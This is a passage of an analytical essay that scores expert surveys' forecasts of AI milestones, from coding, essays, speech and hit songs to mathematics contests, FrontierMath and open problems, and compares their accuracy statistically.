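The coding milestone was to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists.

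In July 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described a model called Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It had learned from public code, and it solved 28.8% of 164 new programming problems at the first attempt, some of them comparable to easy job-interview questions. It could easily write quicksort, since the public code included many copies of it. The milestone's phrase "given only" more naturally describes the request than the system's training data, and on that reading the milestone arrived about three years before the aggregate date. Respondents may instead have imagined a program that works out the algorithm from the examples, in which case Codex had an unfair advantage. Only about two years before Codex, in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the 11 specialists asked when the milestone would have a 50% chance of being met gave a median wait of ten years.

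Three milestones involved answering questions. Two required a system to find answers on the internet and answer better than an expert who could also search. One of these covered simple facts, such as the name of the poison in oleander, and the other covered open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave. The third required only "good answers" to questions with no definite correct answer, such as what causes the demographic transition.

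Alexander dates all three to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. That date is convincing for the third but generous for the other two, because ChatGPT could not search the web at first and often invented facts.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested open-ended question answering more directly, using a language model trained to search the web and cite what it found. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the model's answer to one written by a person using the same browser. These people were contractors, not experts on each topic, so the test was easier than the survey's.

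An expert with a search engine should get nearly all simple factual questions right, which leaves machines little room to do better. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) collected short factual questions that OpenAI's models tended to get wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory, and OpenAI later reported 90% for a version that could search. When another person answered a sample of the questions, 94% of the answers matched the answer key. By this stricter standard, machines had not clearly overtaken people by early 2025, and the experts' aggregate forecast of 2023 was too early.

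### The history essay

The essay had to be for a high-school history class and "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The survey's sample title was about how whaling affected the industrial revolution.

Levermore judged the essay milestone unmet in February 2023. In the comments on another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* (2023), a reader gave an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, "a 5 - maybe a 6". Levermore replied that this was not quite a high mark. He thought GPT-4, released that March, did meet the criteria, though he had not looked into it in depth.

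Exam scores and teachers' ratings are better evidence than one reader's mark. OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for college credit and in which essays count for 40% of the score. GPT-3.5 scored 4 out of 5 and GPT-4 scored 5. However, GPT-4 scored only 2 on each of the two English exams, which depend more on essays. In Herbold and colleagues (2023), teachers rated argumentative essays by both models above essays by students. Together, these results put the milestone at the end of 2022 or early 2023.

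Passing plagiarism detectors was the easier part, because in 2016 the term meant software that looks for passages copied from existing documents, and a language model mostly writes new sentences. The question did not mention detectors that try to recognise AI writing, which came later.

The raw median of 7 years gave a date of mid-2023, and Alexander finds this accuracy astonishing. But only 20 of the 42 respondents answered the version of the question that produced it. The other 22 gave a median chance of 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which put even odds at 2036. Their 25% forecast has a squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The aggregate date, the start of 2026, is about three years late.

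### One model, several milestones

In 2016, research on question answering and research on generating code mostly used different data, programs and tests, so it was reasonable to forecast each task based on its own difficulty. A single kind of training later turned out to work for all of them.

To predict the next word, a language model gives a probability to every possible one, and training adjusts the model to reduce

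−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the word that actually comes at position t. (In practice, the units are often parts of words.) The sum is small if the model gave high probabilities to the words that really followed. After "The poisonous substance in oleander plants is", it can do this only if it has learned something about oleandrin. After the title of an essay it has to continue with an argument, and after a comment that describes a function it has to write the function. The internet has plenty of examples of all three.

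A second stage of training, based on people's demonstrations and ratings, makes the model carry out a request instead of just continuing the text. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that raters preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The second stage takes little compute compared with the first and makes a model more useful for many tasks at once.

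According to Alexander, judges ruled that ChatGPT by itself met five of the survey's milestones. Judging by his table, these were the three kinds of question, sorting lists much longer than those in the training data, and explaining a game program's moves to a layman. ChatGPT arrived 6.4 years after the survey, and the aggregate forecasts for the five tasks ranged from 6.2 to 10.2 years. Three of the forecasts were more than three years too late, and the other two were right to within a year. By the raw medians, which Alexander uses, two of the five tasks arrived late and three arrived early, so a count of early and late arrivals treats this single release as five separate results.

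An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a general method for handling language appears before some deadline. If it appears, each of five tasks has a 90% chance of being solved in time, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. Every task then has a 50% chance overall. If the tasks were independent, all five would succeed with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Here the probability is

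0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

and the probability that all five fail is also 30%. A forecaster who gave each task 50% would be perfectly calibrated and would still see all five go the same way most of the time.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. For n forecasts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the example ρ is 0.64, so the five tasks provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The true correlation between the survey's milestones is unknown, but the experts' misses and successes should both count for less than they would if the milestones were independent. If language models had stalled in 2020, the essay forecast would now look too optimistic, as would the translation forecast and most of the others in this group.

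The survey can't show whether respondents expected the tasks to arrive together, because they didn't have to estimate how likely that was. But their forecasts show that most did not expect general progress in language to come as quickly as it did.

The milestones also cluster because each can be recorded only once someone has tested for it. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that machines might already be able to write the history essay, answer the factual questions and read aloud like a voice actor. As far as they knew, nobody had tried the latest models on those tasks. ChatGPT's release that November let millions of people try at once, so some of the milestones dated to that month were probably feasible earlier.

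### Speech

The transcription milestone was to transcribe speech with various accents in a noisy place as well as "a typical human". In October 2016, less than four months after the survey closed, Microsoft reported a system that made errors on 5.9% of words in recorded telephone conversations, the same rate as professional transcribers. But the calls were in American English, and Microsoft had trained the system on similar recordings.

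OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, about a year and a half before the aggregate date, fits the wording better. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio of very mixed quality. Like a language model, it learned to predict each next piece of text from the text so far, but it also used the recording. On 25 varied recordings, its error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of a professional human transcription service's. However, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that roughly 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, a mistake a human transcriber would rarely make.

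The fixed-years group was more optimistic about this milestone, giving it a 65% chance within ten years, while the other group gave it 50%. Levermore lists transcription among the tasks for which the fixed-years form produced later dates, but AI Impacts' figures show the opposite.

The milestone for reading aloud requires that an expert listener be unable to tell the AI's recording from a voice actor's. Google's Tacotron 2 came close in December 2017, when listeners gave its sentences an average of 4.53 out of 5 and professional recordings 4.58. In direct comparisons, listeners slightly preferred the professional. Levermore and Alexander both counted the milestone as unmet in early 2023. By 2025, Lavan and colleagues found that people judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, against 62% of real ones. That study used short clips and ordinary listeners. A voice actor reading a long passage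 also has to choose where to pause and what to stress, and no published test seems to have asked experts to judge whole passages. The aggregate forecast of mid-2025 looks about right, or slightly late.

### Songs

The 2016 milestone was to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as an audio file. Zhang and colleagues changed this in 2019 to a song that "reaches" the Top 40. The later wording is much easier to check, but it is a different test, because a song can be good enough to chart and never do so.

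Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an experiment with more than 14,000 people. They put the same 48 unknown songs on several copies of a website, and on most copies visitors could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but luck mattered a great deal for the rest. One song came first on one copy of the site and 40th on another.

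AI songs began to appear on charts in 2025. "Walk My Walk", by an act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country download chart. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* notes that the act has never said it used AI, although no human singer is credited. People now buy so few downloads that a few thousand sales can top such a chart. In April 2026 "Celebrate Me", by the AI persona IngaRose, was the top seller on iTunes in the United States and worldwide, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). Afisha Daily's *ИИ-песня заняла первое место в чарте iTunes* reports that the song had appeared in almost 300,000 TikTok videos, and that people praised the lyrics in many of them. A person wrote the lyrics, according to IngaRose's account.

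The Top 40 usually means the upper part of the Hot 100, Billboard's main chart, which combines streaming, radio play and sales. The best candidate there is "Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. After months of argument about how the song was made, Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (August 2026) reported that a Treblo executive appeared to confirm it was AI-generated. A song can reach the Hot 100 without reaching the Top 40, so this does not yet show that the milestone has been met. It does show that chart success depends only loosely on quality, since Stereogum calls the song "genuinely terrible". Fenix Flexin also already had an audience from the group Shoreline Mafia, which an unknown program would not have.

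The number of attempts also affects whether AI produces a hit song. The streaming service Deezer was receiving up to 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by late 2025, according to Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). At that rate, it would receive about 18 million a year, and if each had a one in ten million chance of becoming a hit, one or two a year would succeed. Hardly anyone listens to the rest. Thubron's *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one* cites Deezer's figures that AI music made up 0.5% of streams in June 2025 and that 70% of those were fraudulent, played by software to collect royalties. Genuine listening to AI music therefore made up about 0.15% of all streams.

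Chart records also miss songs whose makers don't disclose that they used AI. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that the 40% includes music made with AI assistance, and that submitters labelled about a third of these tracks as human-made. If so, around 13% of new releases involve undisclosed AI use, and an AI song may have reached the Top 40 without anyone but its makers knowing.

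The other song milestone is judged by sound alone. Experienced listeners must be unable to tell the machine's song from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In 2023 a song with imitations of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices spread widely online, but a person had written and performed it and used software only to change the voice. Music Times also mentions a survey for Deezer in which 97% of listeners could not distinguish AI music from human music in a blind test. The survey concerned music in general, and fans who know every Swift album would be much harder to fool. The figure also depends on how many tracks a listener had to get right, since someone who guesses on three tracks will get all three right only one time in eight.

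No one appears to have published a test with a named artist. The big record labels have sued the main AI music companies over copyright, which gives those companies a strong reason not to run one. The aggregate forecast is for spring 2027, so it is not yet due.

### Best-sellers

Respondents in 2016 thought a *New York Times* best-seller would be much harder for AI to write than a hit song. The 27 people asked about the best-seller gave an aggregate forecast of 33 years, or 2049.

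Zhang and colleagues report a date of 2034 for their 2019 sample, against 2059 for the 2016 answers. The 2059 figure comes from the same answers that had produced 2049, combined in a different way, so the choice of method alone shifts the date by ten years. The raw medians don't depend on that choice, and they also moved. The median wait for an even chance fell from 30 years to 15, and the median chance within ten years rose from 1% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. But each group had fewer than 20 people, individual answers in 2019 ran from 3 years to 1,000, and the difference is not statistically significant.

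Machines can already write short passages of good fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Expert readers preferred the humans' writing when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the models' writing after further training on the author's complete works. A novel of 80,000 words is nearly 180 times as long as the longest of those excerpts, and its plot and characters have to stay consistent throughout.

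Even a machine that could write a good enough novel might not reach the best-seller list, because sales also depend on who the author is. In 2013 a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first months. Then a newspaper revealed that the author was J. K. Rowling, and the same book went to the top of the best-seller lists. If a publisher disclosed that a machine had written a novel, sales might rise from curiosity or fall because of a boycott, and if the publisher hid it, forecasters wouldn't know to count the book. No novel acknowledged as written by AI appears to have reached the list.

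## Mathematics: forecasts for contests, benchmarks and open problems

Since 2016, forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to be much worse at mathematics than it turned out to be. The same error appears in surveys, paid forecasts and a public disagreement between two specialists, with only a few exceptions.

### The Putnam contest and publishable theorems

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected its two mathematics milestones to take longer than any of the other 30. One was matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates with 12 problems worth ten points each. The problems have known solutions, but a typical entrant solves almost none of them. The other was "routinely and autonomously" thinking of and proving theorems that top journals would publish.

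Grace and colleagues give an aggregate forecast of 33.8 years for the Putnam (early 2050, from 45 respondents) and 43.4 years for publishable theorems (late 2059, from 31 respondents). Alexander compares the median answers from the first two survey rounds, six years apart, which moved from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam and from 2066 to 2037 for the theorems. Forecasts for most of the other milestones moved to later dates.

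AI probably reached the Putnam standard in late 2025. That November the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The model might have seen solutions, because the problems had been online for almost a year. The contest held that December had 12 new problems. A program from the start-up Axiom solved eight of them during the exam and the other four over the following days, with proofs that a computer could check. The survey question set no time limit.

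On this evidence, the wait was about nine and a half years, and the aggregate forecast was 3.6 times as long. The 2022 median forecast was only about a year too late.

### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of high-school contest problems that his group had recently published. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought they were expecting a lot of progress. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI.

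Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due, that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) shows that the result lay in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

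The timing made the miss look worse. A day earlier, the best published score was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. The contest covered three other benchmarks, and AI improved more slowly than forecast on one of them, which tests image recognition against deliberate interference.

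Forecasters adjusted quickly. A year later the best score was 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, places this at the 41st percentile of his July 2022 forecast, meaning he had expected slightly more progress.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8% of contestants win gold medals.

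In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of AI, looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) records his own probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

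Christiano had started at 4% and raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Some types of problem that are hard for people, including most of the geometry, are easy for a machine, and in a lucky year there might be enough of them for a gold. With four contests to try, an AI might well get such a year. He kept his 4% for the harder task of solving the most difficult problem in a contest.

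They also agreed in advance how much credit each outcome would earn. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, log₂(0.16/0.08), because he had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, log₂(0.92/0.84), because both had expected that result. Christiano added that neither had thought about the question very carefully.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a similar question. Its 169 participants included domain experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold by July 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. Both groups also gave low odds to the score that AI later reached on the MATH benchmark, with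 the superforecasters at 9.3% and the domain experts at 21.4%.

Others thought gold was more likely. A reader of Christiano's post opened a public betting market on the question, and another reader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the programs took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini read that year's problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the time limit, scoring 35 points, exactly enough for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

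The IMO's coordinators graded Gemini's answers by the same criteria as the students'. They confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct, but did not check how the system had produced them. OpenAI also claimed gold for solving five problems, but it had not entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers and agreed on the scores. The start-up Harmonic also published computer-checkable proofs for five problems, though its system needed specially written versions of the questions and took days.

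Whether Yudkowsky won depends on which conditions apply. The original challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began, and no gold-winning system met that condition, which Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" when he and Christiano compared forecasts. On the page for Manifold's betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the matter by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. By that test Yudkowsky was right, or at least closer than Christiano, since he had committed only to "over 16%". Christiano's lower forecast, for the hardest problem, held up, as Gemini and OpenAI's model both failed on the sixth problem, which was also the hardest for the students.

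### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI published the FrontierMath benchmark in late 2024, when models could already solve nearly all the problems in an earlier benchmark, MATH. FrontierMath's problems range up to research level, and a computer can check each answer. The best models solved 2.0% of them.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 volunteers predicted the best score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast of 40% was very close to the actual best score of 40.7%. They had some help, because OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open, that its model o3 had scored about 24%.

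Forecasts for the end of 2026 were much too low. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August and forecast a best AI score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd says he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI passed his 2026 forecast before 2026 began, and he puts the best score at 94% by September.

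The comparison is complicated because Epoch published a second version of the benchmark in June 2026, after dealing with errors in 42% of the problems. The panel had made its forecasts about the first version, where a model could lose marks for a right answer. But the correction can't explain the miss. Even if every faulty problem had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 94% of the others would have scored 55% on the original set.

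Epoch keeps its hardest problems in a separate group called Tier 4, and those scores need the same care:

| Problem set | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Tier 4, 50 problems | July 2025 | About 5% |
| Corrected Tier 4, 43 problems | September 2026 | 97.6% |

The second score is from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

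### Open problems

Contest and benchmark problems already have solutions. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving those and finding something new, and he wasn't alone.

The first dated forecast about new mathematics was much too early. In the 1957 address that included their chess forecast, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but people had chosen the problem for it. Even if that proof counts as fulfilling the forecast, it took 39 years, almost as long as chess.

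Recent forecasters made the opposite mistake. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in about 2054. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were more optimistic and disagreed more. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030, but a quarter of them put the 2030 figure at 50% or more. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

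Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, whose median date was December 2035. A solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof.

As late as January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that models were at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians thought it the most significant AI result so far.

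Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI systems had already solved some of the lesser ones. The systems could try so many partly because the mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected the problems on a website and, as Quanta Magazine (2026) describes, worked out sensible versions of those Erdős had stated unclearly.

In July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

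OpenAI's two largest claims are less certain. In September it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Todd wrote in late October that nobody had formally validated the proof and that validation could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules require a proof to be published at least two years before it awards a prize.

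On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Checking the manuscripts without Lean proofs will be slow. At a week each, 300 manuscripts would take one referee about six years.

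The 2054 forecast looks wrong even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, because the Jacobian conjecture was a famous problem and had been open for 87 years when it was settled. Respondents had expected a wait of about 29 years, but the wait was less than two. They were off by a factor of about 18, a much larger error than Simon and Newell made about chess.

Whether AI has met the 2016 milestone on publishable theorems is less clear. The milestone requires AI to routinely come up with such theorems and prove them, whereas mathematicians had already posed Erdős's problems and the Jacobian conjecture. Publication is also a slow test. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had predicted in January that no AI would get a paper into a top journal that year first decided the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous. A lab could probably now build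 a system that meets the milestone, about 33 years before the aggregate date, but nobody has yet demonstrated one to the question's standard.

### Why progress was so fast

Much of AI's rapid progress in mathematics comes from how easily a computer can check answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. AlphaGo learned from self-play in much the same way, with wins in place of correct answers. History essays have no such checker, so training has to rely on ratings from people or another model.

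The method works only once a model succeeds occasionally. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one correct solution (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, so training rarely has a correct solution to reward. A small early improvement can therefore make the next one much easier.

A reliable checker also makes it useful to apply more computing power to each question, because one correct attempt among thousands is enough. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses Gemini to write programs and repeatedly modifies them in search of better results. It suits problems with a measurable goal, such as fitting as many points as possible on a grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle.

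Even without a checker, a model can answer the same question many times and choose the most common answer. This raised Minerva's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. The rest of Minerva's improvement came mostly from training a larger model on mathematical text and having it work step by step. Reinforcement learning was not used, so it can't explain the forecasters' first large error.

Automatic checking does not fully explain the Olympiad results either. Olympiad answers are proofs, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out that a language model can easily write an argument that sounds logical but is wrong. Lean would reject such an argument, but Gemini wrote its 2025 proofs in English, which Lean cannot check. DeepSeek addressed this by training a second model to grade proofs, using marks from human experts, and rewarding the proof-writing model for good grades.

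### From 2% to 4%, and then to 57%

A benchmark usually has a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. If a model's ability grows steadily, its score therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the model solves the few easy problems, quickly through the large middle group, and slowly again at the hardest. When a score has risen only from 2% to 4%, a forecast of 6% made by extending the line would probably be too low.

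The simplest such curve comes from supposing that every generation of models doubles the odds of success, which means the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. A score of p then becomes

2p / (1 + p)

in the next generation. Starting from 2%, the scores are:

| Generation | Straight line | Doubling odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
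| 4 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 6 | 14% | 57% |
| 7 | 16% | 72% |
| 9 | 20% | 91% |

The two forecasts are almost the same for two generations, but by the sixth generation one is four times the other. Todd blames some of his low forecasts on overlooking this. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%.

FrontierMath roughly fits the pattern. The score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% in about 13 months, or about five doublings of the odds, and then to 94% in about nine months, or about four and a half doublings, though the correction of the benchmark inflates the later figure. Progress between those dates was much less regular. If OpenAI's figure for o3 is right, four of the first five doublings came with the announcement of that model.

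The early part of an S-curve also doesn't show when the steep rise will start. Scores look the same at first on a benchmark where AI is about to improve and on one where it will stay at 2% for ten years, so the forecasters of 2021 could not have predicted Minerva's score by extrapolating a curve. They could, however, have given more probability to high scores.

People can also rely too much on the curve. Some volunteers in the AI Digest survey argued that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had reached the steep part of its curve because the best score was already 72%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was only 80.9%.

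## How the expert surveys score as a whole

Forecasts about mathematics were nearly all too cautious, while those about driving were mostly too bold. Across the 32 varied tasks in the 2016 survey, such errors roughly cancelled out as of early 2023, and the respondents scored a little better than someone who answered 50% to every question. By October 2026, when the ten-year forecasts had come due, that small lead had gone, largely because the respondents had been too confident about three video games.

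### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore scored the raw medians from the fixed-probability form of the question. He estimated that the respondents expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be feasible five and a half years after the survey, and he judged that AI had met ten.

A Brier score needs a probability for that exact date, and respondents had given only three points on each curve. He used the last point that the date had passed, or 10% if it had passed none. For simple Python programs, the medians were a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, so he scored that forecast as 10%. His list of forecasts and verdicts is enough to rebuild the result:

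| Chance after 5.5 years, rounded | Milestones | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. Rounding down hardly affects this score, though Levermore thought it penalised the respondents unfairly. Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead raises the Python forecast from 10% to 24% and the overall score to 0.22.

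Another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, gives 0.19, and neither copy explains the difference. The published list supports 0.21. Counting one of the six successes in the bottom row as a failure would produce 0.19, but both copies give the number of milestones AI had met as ten, and changing a verdict should also have changed some other scores that are the same in both.

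Levermore checked whether the forecasts tended to be too early or too late by rescoring them with every predicted wait lengthened or shortened. He also shuffled the dates among the tasks.

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |
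| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

He concluded that the respondents had been fairly accurate, both about the general pace of AI and about which tasks would come first.

A forecaster who knew nothing could have given every milestone a 50% chance and scored 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the respondents. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which ones, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, about the same as the respondents.

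In 2023, the evidence that respondents knew which tasks were easier was weak. The shuffled score seems to show that they did, but Levermore shuffled the dates only once, and that shuffle scored worse than average. Over every possible shuffle, his rounded forecasts score 0.27 on average, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real order.

### Alexander's comparison with the 2022 survey

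Alexander counted how many milestones were early or late relative to their 50% dates and reported six errors in each direction. He took this as a sign that the respondents had no consistent bias. By the dates in his table, six were early and at least seven were late, but the difference is too small to matter.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost entirely new respondents (45 of about 740 had taken part before). This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than forecast and none that came on time or later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

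The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence than it looks, because no milestone could yet have been late. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. Angry Birds and StarCraft have since missed their dates from the 2022 survey too. His second table also leaves out video reconstruction and speech transcription, which his first table counts as done, so the number of early milestones should arguably be 11.

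Respondents to the 2022 survey gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. Programs had met the poker milestone in 2019 and the milestones for grouping unfamiliar objects and writing simple Python in 2021, but the median forecasts were 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two.

Alexander considered whether questions about already solved tasks had confused respondents, who may have assumed that the questions meant something harder. So he looked at the five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which was released about three months after the survey closed. No AI had publicly met these milestones at the time of the survey, so respondents had no such reason to misread the questions. Their median predicted waits were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

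A lab released such a system within months, so the tasks were already feasible by the survey's definition when respondents answered, even if few people outside OpenAI knew what was coming.

He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to accomplish the tasks and the actual order.

### Did respondents repeat a habitual distance?

Alexander suspected that respondents chose their Go dates by naming a wait that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. This habit could also explain why the second survey did so much worse. He compares it with Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. If people always say "six years" for a moderately hard task, and AI solves it in 2023, the forecasts made in 2016 will be off by one year and those made in 2022 by five, even though both groups used the same method.

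Pure habit would have moved every date six years later between the surveys. The median shift was half that, but only two of the 32 tasks actually moved by three years. Sorting Alexander's figures by the original wait shows a clearer pattern:

| Median wait given in 2016 | Tasks | Median change in the date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
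| More than 10 years | 4 | 19 years earlier |

Habit explains the first row well but not the second, where the typical wait fell from ten years to about five. It completely fails to explain the results for the four hardest tasks, which included the Putnam contest and publishable theorems. Respondents did favour round numbers. The median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022. Because the most common figure halved, respondents were not simply giving the same answer out of habit.

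It can also be reasonable to predict the same wait again after the first prediction has failed. Suppose someone thinks a task has a 13% chance of being solved in any given year, and so about a 50% chance of being solved within five years. If six years pass without a solution, they should still say five years, because the chance per year has not changed.

For StarCraft and for learning Atari games in 20 minutes, however, the 2016 respondents' medians were 2, 5 and 10 years for the three probabilities, which implies that the chance per year would rise. Someone with that view who had seen no success by 2022 should have expected to wait about 2.6 more years, if we draw straight lines between the three points. The 2022 median for StarCraft was close to this, at three years, while the median for Atari was five.

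Neither defence works for tasks that AI had already done. A respondent who knew about Pluribus, the program that met the poker milestone, should have answered zero years, and a few respondents did answer zero for such tasks. The 2022 answers probably reflect both a habit of giving round numbers and ignorance of results outside the respondents' own specialties.

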